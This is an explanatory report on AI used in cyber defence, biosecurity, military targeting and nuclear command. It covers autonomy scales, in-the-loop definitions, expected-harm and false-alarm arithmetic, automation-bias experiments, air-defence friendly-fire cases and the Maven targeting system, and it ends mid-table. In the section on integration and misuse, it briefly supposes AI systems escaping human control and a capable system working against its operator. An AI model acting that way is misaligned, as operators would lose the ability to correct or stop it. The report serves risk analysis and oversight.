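# AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity, weapons and nuclear command: functions, failures and catastrophic-risk ratings

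## What integration means and what counts as catastrophic

Institutions whose mistakes can kill large numbers of people now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work. Armies use it to search drone video and help choose targets. Companies and governments use it to watch their computer networks for intruders, and biologists use it to design proteins and look for patterns in outbreak data. Governments are debating how much to use it in nuclear command systems, which warn of an attack and carry orders. Some of this software is narrow, such as a program that only recognises tanks in photographs. Other systems are large language models, which developers train on text and which can answer questions, summarise, write code and operate other software. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, rather than giving one answer as a chatbot would.

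These fields have separate experts and treaties, but the same tools appear in all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops with more than 300 people, gives two examples: a system that finds security flaws in software for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and a system that helps a researcher read a biological dataset may also make a harmful experiment easier.

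### Integration and misuse

Integration means that an operator chooses to build AI into a working system, such as a warning centre, a weapon or a laboratory. Misuse means that somebody deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Both can harm the same institution.

An electricity company might give its security software the authority to disconnect machines that look infected. If the software disconnects the computers that balance the grid, the resulting blackout is a failure of integration. If a criminal gang causes the same blackout by using a language model to find a flaw in the company's software, the cause is misuse. In biology, integration fails if a health agency relies on a model to spot unusual illness in clinic reports and the model classifies the first cases of a new disease as influenza. A person who uses a model to help make a pathogen spread more easily is misusing it. On the battlefield,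 targeting software might label a bus as a troop carrier and an officer might approve the strike, which is a failure of integration. It is misuse if an armed group loads image recognition onto cheap drones and sends them to attack civilians. In nuclear command, a warning system reporting missiles that do not exist is a failure of integration, and an intruder using AI to break into the network and plant the same report is misuse.

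False warnings of attack predate modern AI. In 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported an attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly disregarded the report.

The planted report doesn't fit neatly on either side of the distinction, because an intruder supplies the intent but the damage depends on an operator having built a system that acts on whatever it receives. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Testing against unusual weather can make a warning system more reliable and refusing dangerous questions can keep a chatbot from helping a terrorist, but neither measure helps with the other problem. The Federation of American Scientists attributes much confusion to people using "safety" to mean different things, with some referring to accidents, others to attackers, and others to AI systems that escape human control. Under the definitions above,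 loss of control belongs with integration because the operator's own system fails, though a capable system that worked against its operator would be more like an enemy than a broken part.

### How much the operator hands over

Engineers were grading automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. It also notes that the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. Four coarser degrees are enough for most purposes. A unit searching drone video for rocket launchers can serve as an example.

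At the lowest degree of integration, the AI sorts information. For example, it goes through a thousand hours of footage and passes forty clips to an analyst. Nobody will look at the rest, so anything the software missed is excluded before a person decides anything. At the next degree, the AI makes recommendations, such as which launchers to strike first and with what. Software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides is a decision-support system. At the third degree, the AI acts under supervision, releasing the weapon by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. At the highest degree, the AI acts alone and people find out afterwards what it did.

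*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar progression through five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything, while the observer can only read activity logs or use an emergency off switch.

Problems start at the lower levels of autonomy, though *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* asks for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of such scales, lists over-reliance as a danger at the first level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" at the approver level, where the agent stops only for risky steps or failures.

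### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because the alert came at a bad moment or the link went down, a weapon with a human on the loop fires, while one with a human in the loop does not.

The United States military attaches both phrases to the choice of target. Its rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the categories:

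- A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- A supervised weapon, with a human on the loop, engages targets while operators can monitor and halt it.
- A fully autonomous weapon, with the human out of the loop, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once somebody has activated it.

US policy prohibits none of these. The directive that sets this policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

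The labels are less informative than they seem. A "fire and forget" missile that steers itself to its target after launch counts as human in the loop because a person chose the target beforehand. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI ethics, objects that "in the loop" is ambiguous until the speaker specifies which loop, since it can refer to a strategic decision or a split-second operational one. The American promise on nuclear weapons has this problem. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) quotes, commits the country to a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Warning data inform that decision, but the wording does not settle whether software may filter the data before any person sees them.

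Specialists also disagree about what the weapon is. In *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still picture a drone or a missile, while software increasingly merges sensor feeds, chooses targets and assigns them to many drones at once. They want that software to count as a weapon system itself. The question matters now because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms because people already use them interchangeably. AI and autonomy also differ. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, treats autonomy as a characteristic that AI makes possible, but autonomy doesn't require AI, since an old-fashioned landmine goes off without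 either AI or an operator's decision.

Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim write in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can exercise judgment. An officer who receives thirty strike proposals an hour and has no means of checking them cannot do so, despite being formally in the loop.

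### Grading a crisis

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes "catastrophic" from "existential", which are often used as synonyms in arguments about AI. It grades a crisis by how far it exceeds a state's ability to respond. An emergency triggers local crisis management, and a disaster triggers a regional response. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response, and even then its effects are "initially unmanageable or mismanaged", with large-scale loss of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

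The definition does not use death tolls to set the boundaries. A financial collapse could qualify as a catastrophe with few deaths, and the same epidemic might be a disaster in a country with good hospitals and a catastrophe in a neighboring country with poor ones. The definition also depends on the quality of government, because it includes the word "mismanaged". That helps explain the primer's contestable claim that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China. Drexel and Withers cite the country's record of crisis mismanagement, its censorship of information about accidents, and its push to accelerate AI.

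Philosophers often define the most severe category differently. Bales (2025) uses Toby Ord's definition, which is based on the loss of humanity's potential and so includes a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as well as extinction. Such a regime fits awkwardly on a scale that measures how badly events overwhelm governments, because people would survive and at least one government would still function. Two estimates of "existential risk" may therefore cover different outcomes.

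In June 2024, Drexel and Withers judged that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any single domain, at least in any obvious way. That assessment is now old. By November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers saw "real and rapid progress" in capabilities that matter to national security. Their *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) lists autonomous cyber weapons, wider access to biological-weapons knowledge and damaging malfunctions among the dangers that experts foresee.

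### Four places where danger arises

The 2024 primer also divides AI safety into four dimensions. The first is new capabilities, which are dangerous because of what they let people or machines do, and which include abilities that nobody planned or has yet noticed. The second is technical faults in the AI itself, such as pursuing the wrong objective or failing on inputs that are unfamiliar or crafted by an attacker. The third is the conditions of AI development, where commercial and geopolitical rivalry, weak safety cultures and low spending on safety research affect what gets built. The fourth is the integration of AI into complex systems, which can disrupt those systems even when the AI performs much as its makers expected.

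Integration is the least intuitive of these because much of the change happens in people. Its problems include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and tight coupling, where parts affect one another too fast for anyone to catch an error. Other problems take years to show, such as deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. The more of a task automation handles, the worse people cope when it stops, which is called the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls harder. Staff can also lose their feel for what normal operations look like.

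Suppose a warning centre installs software to read its radar. An analyst who spent ten years with the raw signals can tell when an alert makes no sense. If her successor has only ever seen the alerts, the centre becomes less safe, even though the software has not changed and would get the same score if tested alone. Drexel and Withers add that the issues they list are most likely to lead to catastrophe when they combine.

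### Expected harm

Risk analysts have a simple way to put frequent small failures and rare large ones on one scale. They list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the results:

Expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + (p₃ × s₃) + …

Here p is the probability of an outcome and s is its severity, for instance in deaths. As an invented example, suppose that a system can fail in three ways in a given year. A minor failure has a probability of 1 in 2 and kills 10 people, so it adds 5 expected deaths. A serious failure, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, adds 10. An extreme failure, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 100 million deaths, adds 1,000. The total is 1,015 expected deaths, and more than 98 per cent of it comes from the extreme failure, which will almost certainly not happen in the lifetime of anyone who works on the system.

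Extreme outcomes dominate only where severity grows faster than probability shrinks. In the example, the extreme failure is 10,000 times as deadly as the serious one but only 100 times as rare. Nuclear war and pandemics are the risks usually thought to fit this pattern.

The total depends most on the probability of the extreme failure, which is the figure we can learn least about from experience. If the annual probability is 1 in 10,000, the total rises to 10,015. If it is 1 in a million, the total falls to 115. A clean record cannot distinguish between these, because the chance of a century without the extreme failure is about 99 per cent at the higher probability and 99.99 per cent at the lower. The rate of the minor failure, by contrast, becomes clear within a decade or two. Records of small failures can inform an estimate of the large one only if both come about in the same way, which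 has to be argued case by case.

US security agencies often use a formula related to this one, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which threat and vulnerability together roughly take the place of probability. The Federation of American Scientists recommends it as a heuristic but warns against treating it as a literal equation, because the factors depend on one another. Attackers adapt to defences, so last year's frequency of misuse may be a poor guide to next year's.

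There is little data on AI catastrophes, so experts guess, and a single probability does not show how much of the guess is ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes reporting two numbers. He illustrates them for CSET with a die that has one side known to show stars, two sides known not to, and three unknown sides. Belief in stars, the share that the evidence supports, is 1/6. Plausibility, the share that the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6. The gap between them is ignorance, and it closes as the remaining sides become known.

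*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI, let alone weigh them, and that probabilities then lose much of their meaning. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is too much. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), engineers still judge defence and safety-critical equipment against thresholds set by Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. Governments have agreed on no equivalent thresholds for AI.

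### The domains side by side

The worst outcomes below are scenarios that a specialist could describe step by step, not forecasts. On biology, CNAS (2024) calls it "a fool's errand" to predict exactly how and when such catastrophes would develop. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) calls the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) the most serious long-term risk in the military field. NC3 consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that states use to warn, order and restrain their nuclear forces.

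| Domain | Functions of AI | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Detecting intruders, finding and repairing software flaws, blocking connections | An attack or a defensive error spreads through a country's power, water and hospitals |
| Biosecurity | Analysing biological data, helping to design molecules and experiments, watching for outbreaks | An engineered pathogen starts a pandemic |
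| Intelligence and targeting | Searching and merging sensor data, ranking targets, proposing strikes | A mistaken strike sets off a war between nuclear-armed states |
| Weapons | Navigating, recognising targets, in some cases engaging them | Fighting escalates faster than commanders can stop it and reaches nuclear forces |
| NC3 | Mostly proposed: sorting warning data, supporting assessment, managing communications | A false warning leads to nuclear war |

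## How a wrong output becomes a grave act

A wrong output from an AI system does harm only when a person or another machine acts on it. The steps from error to harm are much the same in every domain. A model errs on input that is unfamiliar or that an attacker has manipulated, the software presents the error with confidence, and a person accepts it. The error then spreads through a tightly coupled system and causes harm before anyone can reverse it.

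### Unfamiliar input and false confidence

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on examples that resemble its training data. If a program learned to recognise vehicles from desert photographs and is later used in snow or smoke, or with a new type of camera, its test score is a poor guide to how often it will be right. Engineers call the ability to keep working under such changes robustness. An attacker can also cause errors on purpose, for instance by painting a pattern on a truck.

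Snow falls by chance and is a problem of integration, whereas painting the truck is misuse. Misuse is worse in one respect, because an attacker who finds a pattern that works can choose when to use it and can use it against every copy of the model.

The confidence that comes with a wrong answer is often a product of the arithmetic. Many image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels. Suppose the labels are tank, truck and bus, and the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. The network computes a score for each label, say 5 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The software then raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the three shares add up to 1:

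Share for tank = e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 148.4 ÷ (148.4 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.98

A score of "tank, 98%" only compares tank with the model's other labels, truck and bus. An operator may mistake it for the chance that the object is a tank, even though the object could be a harvester, which the model has no label for. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of its outputs with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Developers can check this on test data, but calibration, like accuracy, can fail on unfamiliar input.

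Language models convey confidence through fluent prose. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made use of this by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which online text rarely mentions. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in their experiments, got almost every question wrong. Three stronger models did much better, but all failed on the hardest question.

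Confidence in a report can also grow as people pass it on. A false AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, later spoke to Joshua Keating for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026). She said that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment".

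### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. As an illustration, suppose that each day carries a one-in-a-million chance of a real attack. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

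P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

| Arrangement | Real alarms in 100 million days | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
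| One detector with ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two detectors with independent errors, both alarming | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| The same two, but 1 in 100 false alarms has a shared cause | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two detectors that rely on one model and err together | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Improving a single detector tenfold still leaves ten false alarms for every real one. Adding a second detector helps far more if its errors are independent of the first's, because both will then raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). Requiring both to agree slightly reduces detection, from 99 attacks in 100 to 98.

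All of that gain depends on the two detectors failing independently. If both rely on the same model, they fail on the same input, and the second alarm adds no information. This is correlated failure, in which one fault affects many systems at once because they share a model, supplier or data source. Even if only one false alarm in 100 has a cause that affects both detectors, the chance that a double alarm is real drops from 99 per cent to about half. The officer watching the detectors may not know that they share anything, because they may have different makers and screens.

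How much an alarm should be trusted also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm from the single detector is real about 91 per cent of the time. Officers who wrongly believe that war is close will be just as confident in a false alarm.

A person who reviews the output acts as another detector. Her review is very valuable if her errors are independent of the software's, because she can then catch its mistakes. If she tends to believe whatever is on the screen, her errors are correlated with the software's and her approval adds little.

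### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not alert them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the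 advice was right. People who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

The estimated chance that people would switch their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure willingness to defer to AI, not the harm caused by deferring.

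Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished deference to correct AI advice from deference to wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the civilians switched to a wrong AI identification 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right; for rounds with wrong AI advice alone, the adjusted estimates were about 18 and 8 per cent. Both groups failed to take correct advice far more often, in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent of rounds. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some people may just have been sure of their first answer. Their design could not detect errors of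 omission.

Serving soldiers have also shown more suspicion of targeting software than deference to it. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), criticizes legal scholars for often assuming automation bias in targeting without evidence, but acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limitations.

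Because the study's comparison was with human analysts, it does not show how many wrong recommendations the participants would have caught. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, also wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they were being watched. The suspicion may also be directed at the wrong part of the job. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants doubted a robot's moral advice, but one still called it "useful for intel". A false fact about who is in a building would arrive as intelligence, before anyone considers the moral question.

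Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier deference. Their participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. They then had to recall which symbol had been on one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online.

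Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military procedure. Unlike in the aircraft task, the symbol had vanished and participants had nothing left to check, which may explain much of the gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, likewise reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. It also cautions that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

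Feedback also affects whether people are persuaded by a model that has been wrong before. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model over several conversations. When participants learned the right answer each time, a model with a record of accuracy persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had been constantly wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the constantly wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for the accurate one. Intelligence analysts may not learn for years, if ever, whether an assessment was correct.

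In a warning centre, "I don't know" may be the best answer available. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked questions about films and could decline any of them. In the first, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time and people who could consult it 6 per cent. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. The researchers then offered ten cents for a right answer and took ten cents for a wrong one. People consulted the AI less, but those who had access to it still declined no more than 8 per cent of the time. Because the stakes were so small, the result gives little indication of how much more often people would decline if lives were at risk.

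Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

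### Deskilling and the lumberjack effect

Automation can keep people from gaining experience, as it did for the analyst's successor in the imagined warning centre. Some philosophers worry that people could lose moral skills in the same way. The Australian Army Research Centre cites Shannon Vallor's concern about "moral deskilling", the possibility that soldiers who leave hard choices to decision-support systems will get worse at making them.

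The lumberjack effect is the tendency of greater automation to improve performance when it works and worsen it when it fails. For example, one air-defence console might display only radar tracks, a second might also label each track as friend or enemy, and a third might do both and prepare the shot. Usually, more automation makes the crew faster and more accurate. When the automated labels are wrong, the crew with the plain console has an advantage because it has been identifying aircraft all along. The crew with the most automation has to notice the error, work out what is flying where, and then do by hand a job it hardly ever does.

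A good record can make that first step harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Switching off a faulty system also does not necessarily restore people's earlier judgment right away. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

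### Tight coupling and two air-defence failures

Once a person has accepted an error, the remaining safeguard is time to catch it. In a loosely coupled organisation, an order may sit in an inbox for an hour, and a colleague may call to ask about it. Air defence crews have almost no such slack, because they may be killed while waiting for certainty. Two cases that did not involve current AI show what can follow.

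The Patriot is a highly automated US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew followed the system's recommendation and fired, believing it was defending itself. In early April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White. It also mentions a third incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot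 radar.

*Patriot Wars*, a 2017 CNAS report by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the Patriot, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn point to faults in automated tracking and identification, and to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The army was partly responsible for the crews' trust in the system.

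People made more of the mistakes aboard USS Gettysburg, a US Navy cruiser. On the night of 21 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the ship fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target, and nobody died in the incident.

The crew had reason to expect an attack. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to engage US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation. The systems for telling friend from foe were also failing. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends an aircraft a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically,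 had unrepaired faults. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter, and that a radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. These checks should have backed one another up, but the watch team did not know which of them it could rely on. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

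The captain decided to fire, and the investigation found that decision wrong given the information he had. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy's summary, which Seawaves reproduces, cites a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members stepping in to challenge a mistake.

Speed also contributed, as the ship launched both missiles within about a minute. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Some of the faults also affected other ships. A Navy official said the IFF problem appeared "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg shares with many other warships.

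These incidents are strong evidence for the chain of failure but weak evidence about catastrophe. Neither error escalated beyond the aircraft it hit, because the victims were on the same side as the shooters and had no reason to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival hit by mistake would have a reason to retaliate.

### When automation reduces error

People also make deadly mistakes by rejecting correct outputs. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Training that warns officers only about trusting machines too much could make such errors more common.

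*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. Incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The benefit therefore depends on how often the aid is right in the cases where people use it.

A more accurate machine can make up for a less watchful user. If an aid errs in 10 of 1,000 cases and its user catches half of the errors, 5 get through. If a better version errs in 1 of 1,000 cases and the user, who has come to trust it, catches only one error in ten, an average of 0.9 get through. The better version does more harm only if its remaining errors are much graver than the ones it removed, or if they occur together when the system breaks down.

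Adding a person does not guarantee improvement either. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research in which teams of people and machines did worse than the better of the two working alone. In his own survey experiment, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, people kept some control and there was international oversight. Those preferences are sensible, but a survey cannot show how the same officers would act if a missile appeared to be on its way.

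Testing is the usual answer, but a reputation for testing makes people trust a system whether or not the tests covered the conditions in which they will use it. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

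The case for automation is strongest where a task comes up often, conditions in use match those of the tests, users soon learn whether the output was right, and an independent source can catch what the machine misses. Screening email for known viruses comes close to this, but warning of a rare attack does not. The detector in the calculation above raises a false alarm about once in 27 years, and a version with a tenth as many false alarms would raise one about once in 274 years. No officer serves long enough to tell the two apart by watching them, so engineers have to rely on simulations of attacks and false alarms, which contain only the conditions their designers thought to include.

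## Intelligence analysis and target selection

Targeting staff can handle thousands of cases in a single war, whereas an officer in a warning centre may never see a real attack. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), an interview with Jon Bateman about her book on the software involved. A strike requires collecting sensor data, recognising objects in it, merging it with other sources, ranking the possible targets, checking the law and approving the attack. The US military now uses AI for several of these steps.

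### Maven and the chatbots

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. In one case Manson describes, five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Officials also wanted to prepare for a possible war with China, which they expected to require much faster decisions. The project's first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, imagined a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot to get a target's coordinates and attack it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and the data company Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System. Every US combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs military operations, now has the system.

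In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, released an AI Acceleration Strategy. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) explains that the strategy aims for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A memo announcing the strategy, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, also promises three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at all levels of classification. An analyst can therefore use a dedicated targeting system like Maven or ask a chatbot.

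Supervision has not grown at the same pace. Schuler reports that different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures and share no standard for verifying what the tools produce. The Pentagon office in charge of overseeing responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on findings by Congress's audit office.

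### From sensor to strike

Intelligence collection has long produced more material than the available people can review. Maven takes in about 179 data feeds, including signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and some open sources.

Maven's oldest function is recognition, which uses computer vision to label vehicles, people and other things in images. In Afghanistan it began to pick up people whom human screeners had missed. It did badly in the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine because nobody had adapted the algorithms to snow or tanks. US staff gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The retraining worked, but it relied on data that became available only after the invasion had begun.

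The next step is fusion, in which Maven puts drone footage, radar and intercepts onto one map. Correlated failure is a danger here too. If three reports about a building all rely on the same outdated database entry, they repeat one mistake but look to an analyst like three independent confirmations.

Language models came later, and reports differ on what they do. Manson says they speed up the processes around target detection but do not find targets in images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was used inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. US forces also struck roughly 1,000 targets that day, so the report may be attributing the whole system's output to the language model.

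Maven also helps to rank targets and match them with weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. This makes Maven a decision-support system, the second of the four degrees of integration described earlier.

Legal review depends on people. Commanders must distinguish military objects from civilian ones and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Specialist teams helped them by drawing up "no strike" lists of schools and religious sites, checking how many civilians lived near a target and proposing smaller weapons. According to Michigan Public (2026), Hegseth cut those teams by 90 per cent. The cuts came while the military was buying software that produces more targets.

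A commander then decides whether to strike. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. In Maven, users can click quickly through the remaining steps of the cycle. A human is in the loop throughout. Weapons that select their own targets raise separate problems.

In the war in Ukraine, a US targeting cell found Russian equipment and passed Ukrainian forces what it called "points of information", a term chosen to stay short of the legal definition of a target. Ukrainian forces then attacked, sometimes within seconds. In such an arrangement, each side could assume that the other had checked the target.

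Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon when Maven was new, argues that AI let Israel pursue targets in Gaza faster than its military could responsibly process them. This is an interviewer's judgment rather than a measurement. It is consistent with the experiment described earlier, in which Israeli personnel trusted targeting software less than human analysts, because even a sceptical officer with a long queue of targets has no time to investigate each one.

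### How volume shrinks each check

An official told Manson that the technology had taken US forces from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised this to as many as 5,000. These figures come from a techyes article (2026) about her book.

Suppose, for illustration, that a headquarters has enough reviewers to give each of 100 targets half an hour a day. That is 50 hours of work. If the number of targets rises and the staff stays the same, the time for each target falls as follows:

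| Targets a day | Average interval between targets | Review time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 30 minutes |
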